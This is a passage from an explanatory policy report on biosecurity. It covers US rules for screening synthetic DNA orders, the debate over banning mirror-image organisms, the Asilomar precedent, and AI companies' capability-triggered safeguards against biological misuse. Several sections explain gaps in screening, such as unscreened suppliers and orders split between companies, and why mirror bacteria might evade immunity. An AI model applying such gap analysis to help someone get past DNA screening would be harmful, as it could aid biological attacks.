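A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. As with the gain-of-function ban, false assurances can lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. The requirements are being phased in and take full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended tying funding to screening. None of the reforms that followed SARS, Ebola or COVID-19 took as long, although voluntary screening covered much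 of the market in the meantime.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who has long warned about engineered pandemics, also welcomed the policy but thought some of its key terms were vague.

### Buyers without federal money

NSTM-6 binds only people and institutions that take federal research money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A private company, a wealthy amateur or a terrorist can still legally buy from a supplier that does no screening. This is a serious gap because someone planning an attack is unlikely to rely on federal funding.

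The policy will still reach some private buyers indirectly. A supplier that has built a screening system for its university customers may well use it for all customers, but NTI points out that nothing requires this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

Closing the gap requires a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would order the Commerce Department to regulate synthesis. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the rules would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, and auditors would test whether suppliers complied. The department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. PolicyRisk notes that the bill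 would also require methods for spotting suspicious orders split among several suppliers. Violators could face large civil penalties, according to BillTrack50.

A bipartisan group introduced H.R. 10197 in the House on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", so it too reaches beyond federally funded research. The Senate bill is also meant to reorganise biosecurity more widely. It would order a review of the government's existing powers and set up a "sandbox" for testing new approaches.

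NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants Congress to merge them. In its preferred version, the Commerce Department would write the rules and NIST would test the screening systems. The rules would cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers, and would apply to their sales abroad. Both bills are still in committee and will have to be reintroduced if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

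Support for a legal mandate has become unusually broad. On 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials published an open letter calling for one, as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories asked Congress to act during the current session and to set one national standard instead of leaving companies to follow conflicting laws. Legislators in New York and California had already introduced their own bills.

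The signatures are better evidence of the politics than of the size of the danger. AI companies were asking for rules that would fall mostly on another industry, and the DNA manufacturers who signed could expect a mandate to raise costs for competitors that don't screen. Neither motive makes the proposal wrong, and a company's willingness to accept regulation is some evidence that it thinks it can bear the burden.

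### Progress in other countries

Mehta and Hopkins compare the American rules with those of three other jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who must screen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6, November 2026 | Suppliers to federally funded researchers | Full force in October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary | Published |
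| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers, under rules a regulator would write | Stalled |

The European proposal goes furthest. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue. If the EU adopts it roughly as drafted, Europe will have the universal mandate that American campaigners want, though suppliers will probably need time to comply.

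New Zealand's screening rules are stalled because they are part of a larger bill on genetic modification, and the governing parties cannot agree on other parts of it. Britain published advice similar to the American guidance of 2023 but did not make funding conditional on following it, so Britain has no comparable way to enforce the advice.

Mehta and Hopkins suggest that informal contacts among officials help explain which governments acted. New Zealand has a small market but close ties with the other governments that acted, while China and India have large markets and no national screening policy.

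### What moved policy without an attack

Epstein and colleagues describe the American policies as a series of reactive steps, and governments and companies were reacting mostly to demonstrations. The synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, the Guardian's order and the horsepox experiment each showed that something people had considered hypothetical or too difficult was possible. They worked somewhat like warning shots, except that they came from scientists and a journalist. Governments and companies could learn from them without anybody being hurt, though an experiment that alarms officials may also inspire other people to attempt something harmful.

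The demonstrations had more effect on companies and specialists than on lawmakers. After the horsepox demonstration, the government took more than five years to revise its voluntary screening guidance. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. Federal activity did accelerate, but the count exaggerates the change because it includes letters, reports and bills that never passed.

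By then, COVID-19 had made biosecurity a familiar subject, and from 2021 American intelligence agencies said publicly that other countries had biological weapons programmes. Federal agents' discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas led to more calls for action. AI was probably the most important new influence, because politicians worried that it would help less skilled people design or make dangerous agents, and Biden's order on AI gave officials a way to turn old advice into a requirement. Tests with AI-redesigned sequences have also led developers to update the screening tools.

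Industry support helped throughout, and governments probably could not have regulated synthesis this far ahead of any attack if the companies had fought them. Responsible suppliers were paying for checks that their competitors could skip, so a mandate would help them commercially. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have no such reason to welcome the ban on gain-of-function research, which may partly explain why that policy has been much more bitterly contested.

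### Costs and delays

Screening software is cheap to run, and some of it is free. The main expense is the time experts spend reviewing flagged orders, nearly all of which are legitimate. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and each review costs $100. The reviews then cost $100,000 a year, or $1 per order. That is 0.5% of revenue if the average order is worth $200, but 10% if it is worth $10. Falling DNA prices therefore make human review harder to afford, as the German firms found in 2009.

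A false alarm in screening usually means some questions and perhaps a delay for the customer. This is much less harmful than a false alarm from BioWatch's air samplers, which might lead officials to frighten a city, so screening can tolerate many more false alarms. But delays matter to a laboratory that orders DNA every week, and they could matter a great deal to scientists designing a vaccine during an outbreak. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) lists low cost and little inconvenience for legitimate customers among the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening.

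Institutions will also have more paperwork, and Esvelt expects NSTM-6 to add greatly to the work of universities' biosafety officers. Endy worries that NIST must do a lot in a short time without a guaranteed budget. According to BillTrack50, a narrower bill, H.R. 3029, which reached the Senate in July, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST's work on screening, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Tests of screening systems are the best feature of the new policy, and they could lose most of their value if the government doesn't fund them.

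Regulation might hurt small suppliers most, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could entrench the biggest firms. They hope that small suppliers that can't afford to build their own screening systems will be able to buy screening from independent services.

### The weakest supplier

The most serious objection to screening is that one careless supplier might undo everyone else's work. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 companies worldwide supply synthetic DNA, and that only a small fraction have screening arrangements that outsiders can identify. Even suppliers that screen have compiled their lists separately. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* warns that a customer could try several companies,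 hoping that one would not flag the order.

How well partial screening works depends on whether the buyer knows which suppliers screen. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, Sentinel's strategy for 2030, sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Suppose 80% do, and nine in ten of those would catch a particular dangerous order. If the buyer chose a supplier at random, the order would have a 72% chance of being caught, and a report to the FBI might follow. If the buyer knew which suppliers did not screen and ordered from one of them, the chance would be zero. The strategy therefore also calls for enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through.

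That goal conflicts to some extent with the public list of certified suppliers under NSTM-6. Researchers need the list to comply, but it also shows which companies have not qualified. Some of those companies may screen anyway, so a buyer could not be sure that an unlisted company would skip screening. The conflict would mostly disappear if the law required every supplier to screen.

Suppliers abroad are harder to regulate, although American rules have some influence over them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States purchase 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A universal American mandate would apply to foreign companies that want to sell to these buyers, and it might reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. Screening of the other half would depend on other countries' rules and companies' own choices.

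A system with such gaps can still be worth having, because an attacker who must search for a careless supplier loses time and may reveal the plan to a careful one, and the records can help investigators afterwards. But screening can't be the only defence. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier, and would like more spending on vaccines and hospitals. Monrad and colleagues accept that technical change could make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would give it lower priority if that happened. Sentinel has started a second programme to look for safeguards elsewhere in the supply chain, beginning with contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

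## Stopping mirror life before it exists

When governments began to regulate synthetic DNA, nobody had used it in an attack, but experiments had shown that someone could build a virus with it. Nobody can give such a demonstration for mirror life because no mirror-image organism exists, and most estimates put the first one 10 to 30 years away. Even so, many biologists, including some who once hoped to make a mirror organism, want governments to prevent anyone from making one.

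### Molecules with a handedness

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms that, like left and right hands, have the same parts but can't be turned to match. Chemists call this property chirality. The two forms of carvone contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because the receptors in the nose are chiral too.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, but living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism* describes how Louis Pasteur discovered mirror-image molecules in the 1840s by sorting crystals under a microscope, and then noticed that material from plants and animals nearly always had a handedness while minerals did not. Biologists have since found that everything from bacteria to people builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed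 sugars. Nobody knows why, but the opposite arrangement should work just as well. Similarly, the parts of a machine rebuilt with every screw thread reversed would still fit one another, but not the original spare parts.

Chemists can already make mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking these down, so a mirror-image drug may last longer than an ordinary one and provoke a weaker immune reaction. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes such molecules as useful and not a focus of concern, unlike mirror-image organisms, which could reproduce.

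Nature can't produce a mirror organism, because evolution proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse all of an organism's molecules at once. Pre-emptive control could therefore eliminate the risk from mirror life, which it can't do for influenza, by ensuring that nobody ever makes a mirror organism.

### How mirror bacteria might spread

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the main warning, was written by 38 scientists and concentrates on bacteria. An immune system has to recognise an invader before it can fight it. Immune cells carry receptors that fit the molecules of ordinary bacteria. They also cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. The handedness of the molecules matters at each step. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting and did not reliably lead to antibodies, so Adamala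 and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to escape many immune defences.

Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and the gut, and a healthy immune system kills them. Mirror bacteria would presumably get in the same way. If the body failed to stop them, they might multiply until they killed the host, without the adaptations that most pathogens need to infect a particular species. A single strain might then threaten people, livestock, wild animals and crops.

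In soil and water, viruses called phages infect bacteria, and single-celled predators eat them. Phages could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest one. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would spread like an invasive species and go on infecting people, animals and plants from the environment. Isolating patients would then do little to stop the disease, because people could catch it from the soil.

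WHO expects only a few existing antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria. Companies could probably develop new drugs and vaccines slowly, but nobody could treat every wild species or every field. A mirror bacterium that behaved as Adamala and colleagues fear would therefore be the kind of persistent agent that could make a collapse permanent. They say only that they cannot rule this out, and they call their analysis uncertain.

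### How the warning came about

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out in 1992, after another team had made the first mirror-image protein, that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. For almost 30 years hardly anyone followed this up. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. One participant, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that nobody there was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease (Ornes 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

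The foundation awarded $4 million that year to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the grant. Public funders in China and Europe supported related work.

The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity research at MIT, which included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he later consulted. Over the next two years a growing group of scientists tried to show that the worries were unfounded. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, first assumed that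 the body could make antibodies against any shape, mirrored or not. He changed his mind after considering all the steps that must happen before the body makes antibodies.

The group published its warning in Science in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. The 38 members included Adamala, Glass and two Nobel laureates. The group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be exceptionally dangerous, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

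Scientists rarely argue against their own research, so the reversal is good evidence that the warning is sincere, though weaker evidence that it is right. People who have spent two years persuading one another may share a blind spot, and the 38 scientists asked outsiders to look for one.

### Two years of meetings, and one ban

Scientists spent much of 2025 discussing the warning. A February conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering led to an appeal not to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. By April, according to Zadeh, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent its creation. Further meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

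Several American funders announced they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. In February 2026 Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He thought a promise not to do research leading directly to mirror life should be uncontroversial.

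WHO's answers, which appeared the same month, pointed governments to its existing guidance on responsible research and set no new rules. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, came out in March 2026, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. It went further than WHO by proposing a dedicated global forum to define "red lines" well before anyone could cross them. The board warned that progress with mirror molecules could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, so more people might try.

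The firmest measure so far came in July 2026, when the U.S. Government included the "creation of mirror organisms" in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The mirror-organism ban is a six-word footnote, and the policy does not define a mirror organism or mention the technologies that might lead to one. A scientist working on such a technology would have to judge whether it had more than a trivial chance of producing a banned result. Purely computational design is mostly exempt.

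The ban imposes almost no burden and has not yet stopped anyone, because no laboratory appears to be trying to build a mirror organism. Officials must review the policy at least every four years, so they should have reviewed it twice by the earliest date when mirror life is estimated to become possible.

On 17 November 2026 RAND published *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026), which explains the science, the risks and the policy debate to officials new to the subject. RAND says scientists might develop mirror life in the next 10 to 30 years. The warning's supporters gave the same range two years earlier, which suggests the estimate is rough.

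These endorsements are less independent than they look. One of the RAND guide's five writers, Matthew Nicotra, also signed the warning in Science. Several signatories helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that asked the US National Academies to hold the Washington workshop. The Fund, which gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also staffs the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations for governments. Two of the group's four chairs signed the warning. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), an account of a debate in Geneva, raises this issue under the heading of who funds the science and who funds the alarm. These ties don't make the warning wrong, since someone has to fund unfashionable research on risk, but the number of organisations repeating the warning is a poor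 measure of how many have tested it.

### What the sceptics dispute

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou, is the most prominent critic of early restrictions. His laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, so he knows the difficulties first-hand, but restrictions could also harm his own research. He told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". A cell contains hundreds to thousands of kinds of components, and his group needed nearly four years to make one mirror-image protein fragment. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary living cell from separate parts.

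Zhu worries that people will confuse mirror-image molecules with mirror-image organisms. Dozens of the molecules are in development as drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases, and mirror-image enzymes might one day break down plastic waste without decaying quickly themselves. Zhu compares a ban at this stage to outlawing alternating current before cities were electrified. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, likened it to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road".

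The 38 scientists agree with Zhu that mirror life is a long way off, and they want research on mirror molecules to continue. His argument is strong against broad restrictions, which they did not propose. It also has some force against narrow ones, because a cautious funder might avoid the whole subject, much as universities may drop research that only resembles banned gain-of-function work. His point about distance is a weak argument against banning the organism itself, because a rule against making a mirror bacterium restricts very little if nobody can make one for decades.

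#### Food

Other critics doubt that mirror bacteria could live outside a laboratory. Much of what bacteria eat comes from other living things and has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. Ellington expects them to be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and survive poorly.

Glass says many of the signatories once thought the same. They changed their minds after concluding that the environment and the insides of animals contain enough nutrients without handedness to feed mirror versions of some bacteria. They add that a lack of predators might make up for a poor diet. This answers the claim that mirror bacteria would starve, but bacteria that find food can still lose out to better-fed competitors. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), a record of the Washington workshop, lists competition for food, survival in nature and exposure to predators among the questions participants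 could not answer.

#### Immunity and drugs

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror organisms would escape the immune system is not strong. He told BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror-image amino acids had provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics should work because they don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs. Others point out that the sugar chains on cell surfaces, which help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, already exist in nature in both left-handed and right-handed forms.

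The two sides cite different experiments, none of which involved a whole bacterium. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but Ireland describes the evidence on immunity as less certain. The centre is now offering grants to study both questions in the laboratory without bringing anyone closer to a mirror organism.

Such studies can narrow the disagreement but probably not end it. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, who notes that nobody knows whether mirror organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside controlled conditions. The only full test would be to make one and release it, which everyone wants to avoid.

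#### How much the doubts matter

Suppose the sceptics are very probably right, and there is only a 1% chance that a mirror bacterium loose in the environment would kill a tenth of humanity. If somebody made one and it had a 10% chance of escaping, the expected toll would be about 820,000 deaths. Mirror bacteria would need to offer enormous benefits to justify that. Their main proposed use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, a statement from the J. Craig Venter Institute, says the institute's researchers can think of no use that would offset the risks.

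The doubts are not a good reason to allow mirror bacteria. A sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, instead of 1%, would expect 82 deaths and might reasonably care more about lost medicines, but it's hard to see how anyone could be so confident when the experts disagree about what the bacteria would eat. The doubts matter much more for earlier steps, which have larger benefits and pose less danger.

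### Molecules, ribosomes and cells

The UK Government's note *Mirror life* (2025), based on an expert meeting that January, calls for a clear distinction between components and anything able to copy itself. Most people in the debate accept this distinction but disagree about the technologies in between, above all the mirror-image ribosome. Ribosomes are the cell structures that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins.

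| Stage | Signatories of the 2024 warning | Ting Zhu |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror molecules for research and medicine | Continue | Continue |
| Mirror ribosome | Adamala would stop here | Develop it to produce drugs |
| Complete mirror genome or set of proteins | Prevent | No ban yet; update the rules as knowledge grows |
| Living mirror cell | Do not create | Prevent any that could endanger health or the environment |

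Adamala thinks getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a wide gap would remain between the two, and that the ribosome could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. Even Ellington, who ranks mirror life about 382nd on his list of threats to humanity, suggested at the Washington workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

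Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and runs a company that works on mirror proteins, argues against setting the limit on research just before the final step, because a small breach there would put the world at risk immediately. An earlier limit would leave time to respond to a breach. He wants one that still allows most of the useful research. BBC Science Focus reports one such proposal, which would let suppliers sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not anything resembling a whole genome.

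Zhu would let research proceed until somebody assembles an ordinary self-copying cell from its parts, and then consider rules to prevent harmful mirror organisms. Since a mirror cell would be much harder to build, he expects governments would still have time to act, and they would know more than they do now. If governments committed to this plan beforehand, it would be an if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard once a stated capability or danger appears.

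That would be sensible if governments acted quickly, but the amended International Health Regulations and the American rules on DNA screening both took many years. A checkpoint is useful only if governments can write the rules in the time left after it, and nobody knows how long that would be. Governments could reduce the problem by adopting rules now that take effect automatically at the checkpoint.

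### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had paused their own research once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried cancer genes from person to person. Other scientists worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

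In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments until an international meeting could assess them. They could not enforce this, but as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The pause lasted about seven months.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most of the roughly 150 participants were scientists, and Nobel laureates argued on both sides. The participants agreed to replace the pause with precautions that became stricter as the estimated risk rose. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms, filtered air or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists were not to attempt the most dangerous ones.

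In June 1976 NIH turned this scheme into rules for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment and three levels of weakened bacteria. For example, experiments with DNA from monkeys and apes needed stricter containment than those with DNA from frogs, because a virus hidden in a monkey's DNA was more likely to infect people.

NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. Scientists had tested some of the fears directly. In one experiment they put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The usual laboratory strain had also grown weak after decades in culture and survived poorly in the gut. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from special precautions. The feared epidemics did not occur, and in 1982 the technique gave patients human insulin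 made by bacteria.

#### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar meeting, which people often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves, was "incredibly messy and human", Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, told Ornes. He said that participants started writing guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability for accidents. Technical questions took up most of the time, and hardly anyone spoke for the people the technology would affect.

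The organisers deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Omitting weapons looks serious in retrospect, because the Soviet Union was then building a secret weapons programme that would use the new techniques. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study them.

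The discussion of mirror life includes weapons and deliberate misuse, and one proposal is to ban mirror cells through the treaty against biological weapons. The discussion has been less successful in involving the public. Zadeh reports that Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, expected an outcry after the warning and was shocked that so few people noticed. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes an October 2025 workshop on how to engage the public. Arizona State University, where Guston developed his version of anticipatory governance, helped organise it. The WHO particularly wants poorer countries to take part, because mirror bacteria might harm them most.

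### How far the precedent applies

Ornes wonders whether Asilomar offers lessons for mirror life, since earlier self-governance responded to demonstrated risks of existing technologies. Recombinant DNA technology existed in 1974, but nobody had shown that it was dangerous, so that pause was also anticipatory. The two cases differ more in whether mistakes would be reversible, how many people could make them and who stood to profit.

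Critics of recombinant DNA also feared irreversible harm. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff wrote in 1976 that "you cannot recall a new form of life". But scientists could start with weak bacteria and harmless genes, learn from the results, and tighten or loosen the rules. Collingridge recommended this kind of corrigible decision-making, and it worked partly because the early experiments would have been survivable even if the critics had been right.

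Adamala and colleagues reject the same approach for mirror bacteria. They accept that scientists could make a weakened strain that depended on an artificial nutrient, but warn that evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Someone could also deliberately remove the safeguard from such a strain, which would be much easier than making the first mirror organism. If the signatories are right, the danger from mirror bacteria doesn't come in degrees that levels of containment could match, so the part of Asilomar worth copying is the pause. The graded rules might still be useful for mirror ribosomes and other precursors.

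Far fewer people could make a mirror organism today than could have broken the pause of 1974. Recombinant DNA was cheap, and any well-equipped biology laboratory could soon use it. Mirror life would require large investments and major technical advances, and Ireland reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is now pursuing it. A handful of funders can therefore achieve much of what a treaty would by refusing to fund the research. Their influence will shrink as mirror molecules and synthetic cells become easier to make, and it never extended to a state that wanted to work in secret.

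Commercial interest is also weaker so far. When Berg's group wrote its letter, hardly any companies used recombinant DNA, but Genentech was founded in 1976 and investors soon saw a large market. Congress considered several bills to extend the NIH rules to private laboratories but passed none, partly because scientists and companies opposed them. The market in mirror biology is for molecules, and the scientists who want to sell them have good reason to keep mirror organisms from damaging the field's reputation.

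That could change if mirror bacteria seemed the cheapest way to make a valuable drug. Glass told Zadeh he could imagine a company promising that its mirror organisms were perfectly safe because it would keep them contained. A government would find it much harder to refuse a company with investors and waiting patients than to forbid the work now, when nobody is asking to do it.

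## AI companies' safeguards against biological misuse

No government has adopted Ting Zhu's plan for a checkpoint in mirror-life research, but some AI companies have promised similar checkpoints for their own products. Since 2023, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have tied their safeguards against biological weapons to tests of what each new model can do. They did this before anyone had carried out a biological attack with AI's help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says that there has still been no such attack, and that this is why experts disagree about how worried to be.

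### Advice and design

Two kinds of AI model might raise biological risk. General models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary language. They can summarise research, explain a technique or suggest why an experiment failed, so people with little training might get further than they would alone. Specialised models learn from protein and gene sequences and propose new ones. Drug designers use them, but somebody might also use them to alter a pathogen. Harvard's Belfer Center considers easier access to expertise the more immediate danger and AI-assisted design a longer-term one.

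AI tools for biological design have improved quickly. In March 2025, the National Academies reported that AI could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch (cited in War on the Rocks, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that scientists have used such tools to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked. Those viruses don't infect people, and no published study describes laboratory tests of a new human pathogen designed by AI.

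### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as being able to give a novice significant help in making a known weapon. The company tests whether a new model has that capability and, if it does, must apply a stated safeguard before releasing the model. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that nobody has to predict when the danger will arrive, because the test result triggers the safeguard.

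A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is hard to measure. Companies can't test it by asking people to make one, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work. The results are often ambiguous, so a good commitment also covers what the company will do when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the capability threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

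Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. The company had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under level 2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. In a trial that asked people to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon, those using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. In May 2025, Anthropic could not say whether that was enough to cross the threshold for level 3.

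Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required them unless it had established that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This rule resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle because it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted fewer safeguards.

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief could run a stolen model without the classifiers.

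Applying the safeguards early used some extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That made the decision easier to defend than the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, which could not be undone. Acting early also gave engineers time to find faults in the classifiers before a more dangerous model needed them.

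OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as having "High" capability in biology. This triggered extra safeguards under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework.

### Dropping the promise to pause

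Anthropic's original policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

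Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its models now passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. A single company probably could not provide some of the protections that higher levels would need, such as keeping model weights safe from the most capable state hackers.

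Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, because Anthropic has kept and extended its biological safeguards. But the company is now free not to pause, and its old promise to do so mattered most when competition would make it hard to keep. Anthropic replies, with some justification, that a pause by one company would not delay the danger for long if a rival would soon release an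 equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI's framework has had a similar escape clause since April 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The two companies' biological thresholds are also similar but have different names.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known weapons | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons |
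| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Critical: lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |

Anthropic treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1 and says they have not reached CB-2. OpenAI now applies its High level in biology even to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast everyday model, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*. OpenAI also still acts under uncertainty. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirmed that level for the model OpenAI released in September.

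Mengesha and colleagues warn that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one. A company that misjudges its own model, or prefers not to examine it closely, is therefore unlikely to be contradicted.

### What the 2026 tests found

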